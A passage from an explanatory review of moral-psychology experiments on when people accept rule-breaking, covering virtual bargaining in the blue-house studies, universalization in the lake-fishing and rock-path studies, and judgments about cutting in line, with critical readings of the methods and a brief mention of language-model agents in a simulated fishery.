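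The 2018 version contains a hint that this happened. Levine and colleagues noted there that acceptability seemed to level off at around 60% as the money increased. If 60% of a group accept at least one request, at most 40% can have rejected all ten, well below the overall figure of 59.7%. The researchers assigned participants to offers at random, so the smaller offers probably produced many of the blanket refusals.

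When the researchers excluded everyone who had rejected every case, 123 participants remained. The numbers roughly add up if the 60 who read about the threat are not included. Greater damage still made a request less acceptable, with a coefficient of −0.359, but the coefficient for the offer fell to 0.0727 (p < 0.05). A hundredfold increase in the money offered would multiply these participants' odds of accepting by only about 1.4. This supports bargaining less strongly than the full sample seems to. But if larger offers mainly persuaded people to accept some cases rather than none, excluding those who accepted none would hide much of that effect.

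The researchers suggest that some refusers may think about agreements but also give great weight to following rules in general, perhaps because exceptions make cheating harder to detect. They also point out that the vast majority allowed Hank to break the rule when his son's life was at stake, so hardly anyone treated it as absolute. But this is only weak evidence of bargaining in particular, since someone who judged by outcomes would also let Hank save the boy.

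Their other reply is that refusers may have imagined that the neighbor would be outraged and that no payment would satisfy him. The researchers propose testing this by telling participants that the neighbor would be happy with suitable compensation but that Hank can't reach him. Anyone who had refused because they expected outrage should then change their mind, while a strict rule-follower should not.

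### What Hank owes

After judging the ten requests, participants imagined that Hank had gone ahead, and they said how much he should give his neighbor. Their answers had three peaks, as the agreement-based model predicts. Many participants favored an even split, whatever the offer and the damage. Others favored giving the neighbor the full offer, mostly when it was too small to cover the damage.

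To find the third peak, at compensation, Levine and colleagues removed the even splits and the full payments and averaged the rest. For offers of $10,000 and above, this average rose with the amount owners would demand. It didn't for offers of $100 and $1,000, which makes sense because those amounts could rarely cover the damage.

No single rival model predicts all three peaks. The preference-based model doesn't predict an even split, and the outcome-based model with diminishing returns predicts almost only an even split. But the researchers acknowledge that a mixture of the two models would produce the whole pattern.

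The payments have another weakness as evidence. The analysis included the many participants who thought Hank should have refused every request. For them, the payment can't have been the price of an agreement they approved of. They were presumably saying what Hank owed for doing something wrong, which could follow from an ordinary rule like "pay for what you break". The analysis also excluded any answer larger than the offer, such as $5,000 from Hank's own pocket after he did a $1,000 job.

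The 2018 paper has useful controls. Levine and colleagues gave 151 participants one of three stories and asked which of four options was most acceptable: sharing the money with the neighbor, giving it to charity, refusing it or keeping it all. (Le Pargneux and colleagues later built the same options into their lottery game.)

In the original story, participants favored sharing. Many thought an even split was right, and many others chose $5,000, perhaps because repainting a house costs about that much.

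In the second story, the stranger wanted Hank to paint his *own* house. Participants tended to say that Hank could keep the money, and very few wanted him to share it with the neighbor. This counts against the outcome-based model with diminishing returns, which implies that people should share any windfall with an equally wealthy neighbor.

In the third story, the damage and the money were unrelated. A mix-up that didn't involve Hank left the neighbor's house painted blue, and a stranger gave Hank $1 million unconditionally. Participants were about as likely as in the original story to want Hank to give the neighbor something. But nearly all of them chose a small amount, around the cost of repainting, and almost nobody chose an even split.

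People therefore think it is good for Hank to help his neighbor repaint even when Hank had nothing to do with the damage. A payment that just covers the damage could reflect kindness as easily as an imagined deal. The even split is better evidence of bargaining, because it appeared only when Hank needed something from his neighbor.

### Steve and Carol

Study 2 tested an explanation that Study 1 couldn't rule out, a mixture of outcomes and preferences. Hank reads in the newspaper that painters mistakenly painted Carol's house pink while she was away. Later that day, the stranger offers him $1 million to pick an address at random from the phone book and paint that house blue. He picks the house of Steve, whom he has never met and has no time to contact.

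Carol and Steve are both strangers to Hank, and each would come home to a house in a color they didn't choose. If Hank pays Steve only because he cares about people in Steve's position, he has just as much reason to pay Carol. An imagined agreement gives him a reason to pay Steve alone, because he needs Steve's consent but not Carol's. If he aims to do as much good as possible, he should paint the house and give the money to charity, which would do more good than giving it to a typical homeowner.

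Levine and colleagues analyzed answers from 163 participants, after excluding 46 who had failed comprehension checks:

| Most morally acceptable choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept, and pay only Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept, and pay both Steve and Carol | about 10% |
| Accept, and keep all the money | 3.7% |
| Accept, and give it to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept, and pay only Carol | 0% |

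Of the 95 or so participants who wanted Hank to accept, 86 wanted him to pay Steve and 17 wanted him to pay Carol. Those who wanted him to pay also gave Steve more on average. This is strong evidence that general benevolence doesn't drive the payments, and the near absence of charity makes it unlikely that many people were maximizing total benefit.

But the result doesn't establish that participants imagined a bargain. Hank would be responsible for what happened to Steve's house but not Carol's, so people following the rule "pay for what you break" would also favor Steve. The two explanations differ mainly in how much Hank should pay. Someone who follows that rule should want him to pay for repainting and perhaps a little for the trouble, while a bargainer could demand half a million dollars. How often participants chose an even split for Steve would therefore be better evidence of bargaining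 than their preference for him over Carol.

### A neighbor who would refuse

Whether people would agree to something depends on who they are. In Studies 3a and 3b, Levine and colleagues reused the story of the neighbor on vacation and varied what Hank knows about the neighbor. Some participants read that the neighbor was very reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was very unreasonable, incredibly protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if it left him better off. All participants chose among the four options used in 2018.

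In the first of two preregistered runs, which had 145 participants after exclusions, participants were more likely to favor accepting and sharing the money when the neighbor was reasonable, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The second run, with 582 participants, showed a clear effect. For the combined 727 participants, the test statistic (χ² = 62.5) implies a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points between the two groups, if they were about the same size.

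Participants gave considerable weight to a refusal from an owner who would turn down a deal that benefits him. In this respect they reasoned more like Gauthier, whose bargainers keep their actual preferences, than like Rawls. If they had imagined an ideally rational owner, the actual owner's temper shouldn't have mattered. On Scanlon's test, too, one might expect such a refusal to carry little weight.

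But the descriptions changed how much the neighbor cared about his house as well as his willingness to negotiate. A man who is incredibly protective of his house would suffer more from finding it blue, so outcome-based and preference-based judges should also be less willing to let Hank paint it. The descriptions also told participants more or less directly whether the neighbor would consent, so people could judge the case without imagining any negotiation, by following a rule such as "leave other people's property alone unless they'd be fine with it". A cleaner experiment would keep the neighbor's attachment to the house constant and vary only how he negotiates. For example, he might be glad to have a blue house but refuse on principle to make deals with Hank.

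### Does anyone imagine a negotiation?

The researchers' models of acceptability don't simulate one. In 2018, Levine and colleagues used a version of the logistic choice rule:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × demand)))

Here γ measures how sensitive people are to the difference, and β accounts for harms beyond the damage, such as the neighbor's trouble and the strain on the relationship. The model converts dollars into subjective value by raising them to the power of 0.25, so $100 counts as 3.2, $10,000 as 10 and $1 million as 31.6. The threat to Hank's son had no dollar value, so the researchers arbitrarily set it equal to $20 million.

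The predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.935, but the researchers had chosen the exponent to fit those same judgments. They introduced this way of valuing money partly to explain why acceptability leveled off at around 60%. A simpler explanation is that about 40% of people refuse at any price, which would keep acceptability from rising above 60% however people value money.

The formula at least tests whether there is enough money for a deal. The 2024 regression keeps the two quantities but doesn't compare them in this way. Neither model represents Hank and his neighbor exchanging proposals or considering what happens if they can't agree. The close fit shows that people weigh the money on offer against what the owner would want, which they could do in many ways.

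The most direct evidence about what people think comes from 24 participants who answered open questions in 2018. About 74% said that Hank should accept, and 61% of those brought up paying the neighbor before the researchers mentioned it. When the researchers asked participants to picture Hank imagining a phone call with his neighbor, 76% thought the two would reach an agreement. Nobody brought up charity.

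A few participants also imagined Hank explaining himself to the neighbor afterwards. This is closer to an imagined conversation than anything in the other studies, although explaining a decision isn't the same as negotiating over it. Some participants thought the neighbor would agree but still didn't conclude that the act was right. Only 43% said there was an ethical way to accept the money. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars", and added that the neighbor would make fun of anyone who turned it down. Some people evidently use "ethical" to mean following the rules, even when they think everybody would be happier if Hank broke them.

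Lloyd, a critic of the researchers' wider theory, argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they overstate how many judgments the rule-based and outcome-based theories can't explain. The researchers had already conceded in a footnote to the 2018 paper that either theory could be changed to accommodate the blue house case. For instance, a rule-based theorist could add an exception for cases where the owner would be glad, and a duty to compensate him. That would cover much of the data, but the theory would still need something extra to explain why so many people think the neighbor deserves half.

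Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, question whether agreements of this kind have any moral significance. They asked participants about two outcomes that Nash's theory of bargaining recommends. More than 80% judged one of them immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral. A modeler therefore can't assume that people will approve of whatever the parties would rationally settle on. The findings don't refute Levine and colleagues' claim about rule-breaking, which is only that people sometimes judge by imagined agreement.

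In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the researchers reply to 27 commentaries on the wider theory and use the criticisms to revise it. One commentary accepts that moral thinking is contractualist but denies that it works by simulating a bargain. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun to replace the regression with a probabilistic model.

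### Bargaining by getting angry

Levine and colleagues discuss a theory of anger by Sell and colleagues, which is the rival that comes closest to matching the agreement-based model. On this theory, anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment. A person gets angry when someone seems to have given her welfare too little weight, and her anger pushes him to give it more in future.

Sell and colleagues predict that anger grows with the harm to the victim and shrinks with the benefit to the offender. For example, you would be less angry at someone who smashed your window to escape a fire than at someone who did it for fun. If people find an act less acceptable when they expect it to make the victim angrier, the theory predicts both effects in Study 1.

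The theory can also explain the payments, with an added assumption. Hank might compensate his neighbor to keep him from getting angry, and a separate preference for equal shares could account for the even splits. In Study 2, Steve has a reason to be angry with Hank, but Carol doesn't. The theory also seems to fit the last two studies, since an unreasonable man who is protective of his house would presumably be harder to appease.

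The researchers accept most of this overlap. They suggest that people may also bargain over how much weight to give each other's welfare in general, so they don't have to negotiate each new case from scratch, and that anger could be one way of bargaining over this. On this reading, the theory of anger is related to virtual bargaining. The researchers recommend varying how close the neighbors are and how likely they are to deal with each other again to find out where the two theories differ.

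Another way to separate them would be to ensure the neighbor could never learn who painted his house. Hank would then have no anger to appease, but an imagined agreement would still require him to leave some money in the mailbox.

### What the model takes for granted

The participants, like the model, started with a known rule, that Hank's neighbor has the right to decide the color of his own house. In a village where houses belonged to everyone, Hank might need the consent of the whole village or of nobody. A learner could in principle infer the rule with methods like those of the orchard newcomer, but these experiments did not test that step.

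The story also tells participants who the victim is. In real life, the family across the street would have to look at a blue house, and a neighborhood association might object. The researchers list who counts as affected as an open question. Study 2 shows that participants didn't think Hank owed something to everyone with an unwanted paint job, but it doesn't show how they would treat people with a weaker claim than Steve's.

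Finally, the model needs an estimate of what the victim would demand, which the researchers obtained by asking 100 other people. Hank would have to make his own estimate, and he would gain from making it low. Levine and colleagues warn of this danger, giving the example of a man who persuades himself that his neighbor never liked his lawn and would welcome the bleach. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, add that even people who mean well tend to get this wrong. Research on real negotiations shows that people overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with it. Participants who judge Hank have nothing to gain, so they may imagine the neighbor's side more accurately than he would.

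The stories are deliberately odd, so it's hard to tell how often people reason this way in ordinary life. The researchers suspect that people may reserve virtual bargaining for unusual situations, because constantly checking for exceptions would use up the time that rules save. The stories are also one-offs. Nobody expects a second stranger, so participants didn't have to consider what would happen if Hank's decision set a precedent.

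All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In Study 3b, 99% considered English a primary language and about 80% described themselves as White. The researchers claim only that people can imagine agreements and that these participants' culture treats such agreements as a good reason to break a rule. They suggest that in societies where people trust each other less, insisting on the letter of the rule may seem more important. People there might be just as good at imagining what the neighbor would accept, but still think this doesn't justify painting his house.

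Even in a familiar culture, the method gets harder to use as more people are affected. Hank has one neighbor to think about, but a manager who breaks a company rule may affect hundreds of employees and customers, and she can't imagine what each of them would say. Levine and colleagues suspect that people then use shortcuts, such as asking what would happen if everyone felt free to break the rule in the same situation.

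## Judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it

Someone who can't imagine bargaining with hundreds of people can still ask, "What if everyone felt free to do this?" People ask much the same question about skipping an election, picking flowers in a public park or flushing a paper napkin down the toilet at work. Many people feel obliged to vote, and neither outcomes nor rules easily explain why, because one missing vote almost never changes a result and not voting is usually legal.

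*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people sometimes judge an act by universalization, finding it less acceptable the worse things would go if everyone felt free to do it. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) counts this as agreement-based reasoning, because it is a way of checking whether someone is claiming a privilege she couldn't grant to everyone.

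### Threshold problems

Twenty people are spending the summer at a lake, where they fish in a way that keeps the fish population healthy. Then a new hook becomes available that catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, the population won't suffer. If more than seven do, it will collapse by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it.

Levine and colleagues call this a threshold problem. The act is harmless when only a few people do it but harms everybody once enough people do. If U(n) is the group's total welfare when n people use the hook, then U(1) is at least as high as U(0), because John catches more and nobody else catches less. But U(20) is far lower than U(0).

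Many other social problems don't have this structure. Every armed robbery does about as much harm as the last, and a single driver on the wrong side of the road endangers people immediately. Someone who judges by outcomes would condemn either, so these cases reveal little about whether people universalize. John's hook is more useful to researchers because judging it by outcomes and judging it by universalization lead to different verdicts.

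The researchers first checked whether people find the idea convincing. After exclusions, 130 participants read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and judged which of four explanations were good. For threshold problems, participants accepted the explanation "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses. They accepted the explanation that the act was unfair in 32%, that it harmed someone in 20%, and that the person could have helped more people in 9%.

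But 52% of responses also accepted the universalizing explanation for ordinary harms, such as hitting someone. Approving an explanation that someone else wrote is also weak evidence of how participants would have reached the judgment themselves. The later experiments are more informative because they examine the judgments.

### Universalizing the freedom to act

Levine and colleagues propose that people judge an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, rather than if everyone did it. Judging by what would happen if everyone did it would rule out far too many harmless acts, such as becoming a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and this causes no trouble because few people want to.

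Philosophers developed this version while trying to rescue Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, discusses an example from Scanlon in which someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid waiting for a court. If everybody did that, the courts would be full and the plan would fail, yet there is obviously nothing wrong with it. Thomas Pogge's solution is to imagine that everyone feels morally free to play on Sunday mornings, but only those who want to play turn up. Most people would rather sleep in or go to church, so the courts stay empty.

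The judgment therefore depends on the number of interested parties, the people who would act if they felt free to. If John is the only person at the lake who wants to use the hook, everyone can feel free to use it and the fish will survive. If all twenty people want to use it, the same freedom would destroy the fish, so on this account it is wrong for John to use the hook, even though he knows that the others will hold back.

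In an earlier conference abstract, *What if everybody did that?*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead imagined everyone in a similar situation performing the act. That leaves unclear whether someone who doesn't want to be a dentist is in a similar situation to a dentist.

### The formula and its rivals

The model turns the comparison between the two imagined worlds into a probability with a version of the logistic choice rule:

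P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(t(U(0) − U(n)) + b))

U(0) is the group's welfare if everyone feels bound not to act, and U(n) is its welfare if everyone feels free to act and the *n* interested parties do. The parameter *t* measures how strongly the difference between U(0) and U(n) affects the judgment, and *b* measures how readily people accept an act when the two are equal.

Suppose that *t* is 4, *b* is −2, and welfare is 1 before a collapse and 0 after it. If too few people want the hook to cause harm, the two worlds are equally good, the exponent is −2 and the probability is 0.88. If enough people want it to cause a collapse, the exponent is 4 − 2 = 2 and the probability is 0.12. (The paper prints the two welfare values the other way round. This is presumably a slip, since a collapse would then make the hook more acceptable.)

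John should count as one of the *n*. Otherwise, a robbery would be acceptable under the formula as long as nobody else wanted to commit one.

Levine and colleagues compare universalization with four rivals:

- An outcome-based judge compares the world as it is with the same world after John's act. Nobody else is using the hook, so it's fine for John to use it.
- A pessimistic outcome-based judge expects everyone who wants the hook to use it eventually. John's act then matters only if it could help tip the lake into collapse. If twenty people are going to use the hook, the fish are doomed anyway.
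- A rule-based judge asks only whether a rule forbids the hook, and none does.
- A norm-based judge asks how many other people think it's wrong to use the hook. She doesn't consider the fish. But if nineteen people want the hook and still hold back, she may conclude that they think it's wrong.

The table applies the example's parameter values to the first three models, assuming that welfare falls in equal steps from 1 with three users to 0 with seven. All counts of people include John.

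| Model | Only John wants the hook | Five people want it | All twenty want it | All twenty want it, and no number of users harms the fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Outcome-based | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pessimistic outcome | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Rule-based | High | High | High | High |
| Norm-based | High | Lower | Low | Low |

### Varying the interest and the threshold

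In one experiment, participants read either that none of the other vacationers wanted the new hook, or that all of them wanted it but had each decided not to use it because they worried about the fish. John had talked to all of them, so in both versions he knew that nobody else would use the hook.

When nobody else was interested in using the hook, 76% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use it, compared with 44% when everybody was interested. Stories about gathering mushrooms and clams, hunting birds and trapping rabbits gave similar results. The norm-based model could explain this difference, whereas the outcome-based, pessimistic and rule-based models all predict none.

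The next experiment tested the norm-based model. All the other vacationers said they would like to use the hook but were committed to traditional fishing. In one version, the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook. In the other, any number of people could use it without harming the fish. The other vacationers didn't know about the danger in the first version, so it couldn't have influenced their commitment.

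When there was no threshold, 93% of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 51% when there was one. This is good evidence against the norm-based model, because John's neighbors disapproved equally in both versions. It also shows that participants didn't simply defer to other people's moral commitments, since almost all of them thought John could ignore those commitments when they protected nothing.

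A fairness-based account is harder to rule out. When a separate group explained why it would be wrong for John to use the hook if everyone wanted it, 86% accepted the universalizing explanation, but 56% accepted that it was unfair. Wieland describes a theory by Isabella Trifan on which free riding is unfair when someone acts on a preference that others share but don't act on. John does this only if the others want the hook too. If the hook can't harm the fish, he also isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint. So someone could give the answers that universalization predicts just by noticing whether John was taking advantage of his neighbors.

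### Could doubt explain the results?

People who judge acts by their outcomes might also object to John's act if they slightly doubted that the others would hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that John's extra fish are worth 1 unit and a collapse would do the group 1,000 units of harm. The act then does more harm than good on average if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse. That chance seems larger when everyone at the lake wants the hook, and it is zero when the hook can't harm the fish, so a little doubt would produce both of the main results.

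John might also set an example. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) models this by holding whoever starts a practice responsible for the expected effects of imitation as well as the direct effects. If each act prompts half of another act on average, one act produces two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each prompts nine-tenths of another, the total is ten, which would be enough to destroy the lake. The paper distinguishes this forecast from Kant's test, which restricts the principles a person may act on and doesn't predict what other people will do.

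Levine and colleagues tried to rule out such doubts by excluding participants who didn't accept the premises of the story, including that nobody else would use the hook. They removed 39% of participants in the first of these two experiments and 42% in the second, then 34% and 50% in two later experiments with adults.

The exclusions make sense, but they may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups, because premises like "nineteen people want this and none of them will do it" are harder to believe than "nobody else wants this". The results also describe only people who could accept an unusual story. And a participant can correctly report that nobody else will use the hook while still feeling there is a risk that others will. To check this, the researchers could ask participants to estimate the chance that others would follow John, then analyze only those who say zero.

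### Whose welfare counts

The researchers also tested whether people care about everyone's welfare in the imagined world or only about John's. Some interpretations of Kant focus on the person who acts. Wieland cites Christine Korsgaard's analysis of a man who gets a loan by falsely promising to repay it. On her analysis, the man's principle is wrong because it would defeat its own purpose if everyone followed it, since nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get the money.

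In the original story, this version gives the same answer as the others. If everyone uses the hook, John can't catch more fish, because there won't be any left. To tell the versions apart, the researchers wrote another story, in which John runs a tour boat. A new motor oil would increase his profits and those of the fishermen, but if too many people use it, the fish will die. Even then, John would make his extra money, because his passengers come for the ride.

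Participants still cared how many others were interested. In the low-interest condition, 71% thought John could use the oil, compared with 42% in the high-interest condition, and the gap was about as large as in the original story. Answers from another group confirmed that the story had separated John's interests from the fishermen's. If everyone used the oil, 88% thought John would be no worse off, but only 14% thought the fishermen would be no worse off.

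So these participants weren't just checking whether John's plan would defeat itself. Korsgaard's analysis could still be right as ethics, since it isn't meant to describe what most people think. The result also doesn't show how people combine everyone's interests, because a collapse hurts so many people so badly that participants would object to it whether they added up everyone's welfare or imagined a negotiation.

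### How many people universalize?

The difference between the acceptance rates gives a rough estimate of the share of participants who changed their answer as universalization predicts. This difference is 32% in the first experiment and 42% in the second, although the paper gives the second figure as about 35%.

Levine and colleagues had 350 people judge John's act six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 others interested. Half of the participants read about a fragile lake that could support up to four users and would collapse with seven. The rest read about a sturdier lake that could support ten and would collapse with thirteen. The cases with seven or eight others interested are the most revealing, because that many users would destroy the fragile lake but not the sturdier one.

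Most participants gave the same answer every time, with 55% always accepting John's act and 18% never accepting it. The answers of the other 27%, around 95 people, varied with the number of interested parties. Among them, acceptance dropped mainly at each lake's own threshold, as the model predicts. Selecting people whose answers varied guaranteed some change in acceptance, but not that it would happen at the predicted thresholds.

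This also counts against the fairness account, though not decisively. If people objected whenever John did what others were denying themselves, they should have objected to him using the hook on the sturdier lake when seven others wanted to use it. But someone concerned with fairness might reply that the others didn't need to hold back on that lake, so John wasn't exploiting their restraint.

The 18% who always objected may have been judging by outcomes. When a separate group rated how the vacationers would fare, 14.6% thought that even one person using the hook would make things worse. The two figures are similar, but they come from different people, so the link is only a guess.

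The researchers then fitted two versions of the formula to the answers of the 27%. In one, they assumed that welfare stayed flat until the threshold and dropped to a new level there. In the other, they used the separate group's ratings, which also declined slightly before and after the threshold. They compared the versions with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The version with the ratings scored 609 and the other scored 621. Since both had the same two parameters, the answers were about 400 times (e⁶) as probable under the version with the ratings.

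That is a clear improvement, and it's impressive that one pair of values for *t* and *b* fits both lakes. But the comparison is between two inputs to the same model, so it doesn't show that universalization does better than rival accounts. It also leaves out almost three-quarters of the sample. A separate test on all the participants is better evidence against the norm-based model, because taking the location of the threshold into account improved the predictions (p = 0.013).

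More than 27% of people may follow the formula. If 55% always accept, 18% always refuse and 27% follow the formula with the parameter values used earlier, acceptance should fall from 79% to 58% as interest rises. In the first experiment, it fell further, from 76% to 44%. Participants in that experiment gave only one judgment, while people who judge the same story six times may stick to their first answer to be consistent.

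### Children and the rock path

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that universalization belongs to the highest stage of moral development, which people typically reach only after studying moral philosophy. He assigned people to stages by how they justified their judgments, so he could have missed children who universalize but can't explain their reasoning.

Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 in a Boston park. In one story, children walk home along a path made of rocks, and Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection. Either no other child wants one, or all of them do but have decided not to take any, to keep the path intact. Jimmy is alone when he acts, so he won't set an example.

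In an analysis of only the first story each child heard, children were more likely to say "okay" when nobody else wanted a rock (p = 0.009). The effect corresponds to a gap of roughly 19 percentage points and was less than half as strong as among 201 adults who heard the same stories. The researchers found no sign that the effect changed between the ages of 4 and 11.

Most children didn't distinguish between the stories, though. Of the 180 who judged one of each kind, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* reports that most of the children thought it wrong to take a rock if everyone wanted one and fine if only one child did, which makes the pattern sound much more common than these counts suggest. It also reports that the children couldn't explain their judgments.

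The researchers advise caution because they tested only some of the model's predictions on children and used fewer checks of whether the children accepted the story. In particular, the study varied how many children wanted a rock but never removed the threshold, so a norm could explain the result. The trash-bag experiment showed that even three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm from a single deliberate action. A child who hears that everyone wants a rock and nobody takes one has much better evidence of a norm than that. A version in which the path could never run out of rocks would distinguish universalization from norm inference.

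### Which principle does John's act express?

A person must decide how to describe an act before imagining that everyone feels free to do it. If John uses the hook on July 17, the principle behind his act could be that anyone may use the hook, that anyone named John may, or that anyone may on July 17. These principles would have very different results. For example, if only people named John felt free to use the hook, the fish would be safe at most lakes.

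Levine and colleagues leave this problem open and note that it is a case of inductive inference. An observer sees one act and has to work out the general rule that produced it, much as the newcomer in the orchard had to work out which rule explained why agents walked past the apples.

The size principle won't solve it, because nobody picked John's act to illustrate a principle. All three principles would have allowed him to use the hook that day, so the observer has to rely on her prior. On the island of Hibbles and Glerks, people tended to expect rules to apply to everyone, and a similar prior would favor "anyone may use the hook".

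An observer could also ask what John would have done in other circumstances. Wieland discusses a test that keeps a detail in the principle only if the person would have acted differently without it. John would presumably also use the hook on July 18, and he would use it if his name were Peter, so the test removes the date and the name. The observer can watch John on other days and update her beliefs about his principle by Bayes' rule.

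However, the same test also allows details that favour the person acting. John's principle might be "use the hook as long as no more than one other person does", and this condition belongs in it if he would stop when a third person started. If everyone felt free to act on this principle, at most two people would use the hook at a time, so the fish would survive and the formula would give 0.88, even if all twenty wanted to use the hook. Wieland raises the same problem for a fisher who skips his share of cleaning a polluted lake only when enough others do theirs.

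Some participants may have reasoned this way. They would have accepted John's act however many others were interested, just as someone who judged by outcomes would. So the 55% who always accepted may include people who universalized using a different principle. The researchers could check this by asking participants to state what everyone would be free to do.

Wieland's own solution allows a principle to depend on what other people prefer but not merely on what they do. "Use the hook unless too many others would like to" passes this test and leads to the same verdicts as the model. John may use the hook if he is the only one who wants to, but not if all twenty do. Unlike the model, Wieland judges John's attitude. If John would have used the hook whatever the others wanted, he acts wrongly even when nobody else happens to want it. In the experiment on interest, John had always asked everyone.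 A version in which he never asked would show whether people judge his attitude or only the situation.

### Objections to counting interested parties

What people want can depend on how others have treated them. Wieland describes a husband who leaves the housework to his wife because she prefers to do it all herself, though oppression may have shaped that preference. If we count only the people who currently want more free time, his behavior passes the test. Wieland replies that the husband must try to find out what she really prefers. It's an open question for the psychological model whether people would count someone who has learned not to want the hook.

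The model also compares only two worlds, one where everyone feels free to act and one where nobody does. At the lake, this comparison rules out the hook for everyone, so the vacationers catch fewer fish than they safely could. Two people can safely use the hook at any one time, so the twenty vacationers could take turns, two a week for ten weeks. Virtual bargainers would probably think of this arrangement.

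Levine and colleagues acknowledge that people who seem to universalize may instead be asking which rule would be best for everyone, or which rule everyone would agree to. A story in which John offers to take turns, or has won the hook in a fair draw, would help distinguish these possibilities. If people universalize only the freedom to use the hook, the offer shouldn't change their judgment.

Reusing the answer may also cause problems. Levine and colleagues suggest that someone who universalizes forms a new rule, such as "don't use the hooks", which she can apply again without repeating the calculation and pass on to others. But the rule doesn't depend on how many people want to use the hooks. If interest fades, or the lake recovers enough to support everyone, people may keep enforcing the rule after it has stopped protecting anything, which could be one way useful rules become silly ones.

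### Replications, information and artificial fisheries

The researchers replicated their study of explanations, and they found the effect of interest again in the tour-boat story and in adults' answers about the rock path. But there doesn't seem to be an independent replication or a cross-cultural test yet. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) reviews the evidence for universalization and describes only one other set of experiments, from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, which Levine also co-wrote. He lists cultural variation in agreement-based reasoning as an open question. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), another paper Levine co-wrote, also applies universalization to breaking an existing rule.

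A cross-cultural test would be especially interesting in communities that manage a real fishery. People there might universalize more because they have seen stocks collapse, or less because they already have rules about equipment. Levine told MIT News that regulation has already solved many of these problems, so people don't need to work out whether to pay for the bus. She expects universalization to be more useful in new situations, such as deciding whether to wear masks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

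Universalizing also takes a lot of information. John knew how many people wanted the hook and how many users the lake could support, and participants learned both numbers from the story. Outside an experiment, people rarely know either. Levine suggests that this may be why people don't seem to universalize about climate change, since they may not know how much harm certain actions could do.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applies the idea to a simulated group of language-model agents who share a fishery and decide each month how much to catch. To encourage universalization, the researchers added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount, which they set to the largest sustainable catch. An agent that then fished less might have universalized, or it might simply have used the number it was given.

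The prompt doesn't help every model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found no improvement for the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all twelve months without the prompt. Every agent in the simulation really does fish, so an agent could reach the same conclusion by predicting what the others would do as by universalizing. To tell prediction from universalization, researchers would have to give an agent John's problem, in which everyone else wants to take more but the agent knows they won't. They could also give some agents only the sustainable limit and ask others only what would happen if everyone did the same.

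## Judging when it is acceptable to cut in line

People had to work out a rule for the new hook at the lake, but they already know the rule about waiting in line, even though few have seen it written down. They also accept exceptions to it. A man in a deli who has dropped his soup spoon can usually walk straight up to the cashier and ask for another, but he can't skip the line to order a second soup.

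Someone judging whether it is acceptable to cut in line can consider the rule, the purpose of the line, how this particular breach affects the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in the same position cut in. Researchers have tested models that combine these considerations in different ways.

### Twenty-five reasons to cut

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, at a bathroom or at airport security, and said whether various people could cut in. There were 25 scenarios in all, including these:

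| Who wants to cut | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Deli: a diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli: a customer who dropped his soup spoon | 85% |
| Bathroom: someone who may have left a jacket inside | 80% |
| Airport: a traveler whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Deli: a customer who wants more tap water | 56% |
| Airport: a traveler who left a jacket at the check-in counter | 50% |
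| Deli: a customer who wants another soda | 31% |
| Deli: a customer with questions about a catering order | 31% |
| Deli: someone who wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Airport: a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

These percentages are calculated from averages in the paper's appendix. The averages seem to cover about 400 people, so they probably include participants who failed the attention check. Those who passed may have been stricter. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reuses the scenarios and reports only 5% for the traveler with three hours to spare, based on 86 responses.

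Most participants let the diabetic cut in line but not the customer with the catering order, even though the researchers classified the diabetic as wanting the deli's main service and the other customer as not wanting it. Participants therefore weren't applying a simple exception such as "you may cut if you don't want what the line is for".

Participants also rated how much cutting would help or harm the person who cut, the first, middle and last person in line, and everyone in line together. They estimated how likely the situation was to occur on a given day. To measure universalization, the researchers asked how things would go for customers if everyone in this situation cut. This rating correlated most strongly with the verdicts.

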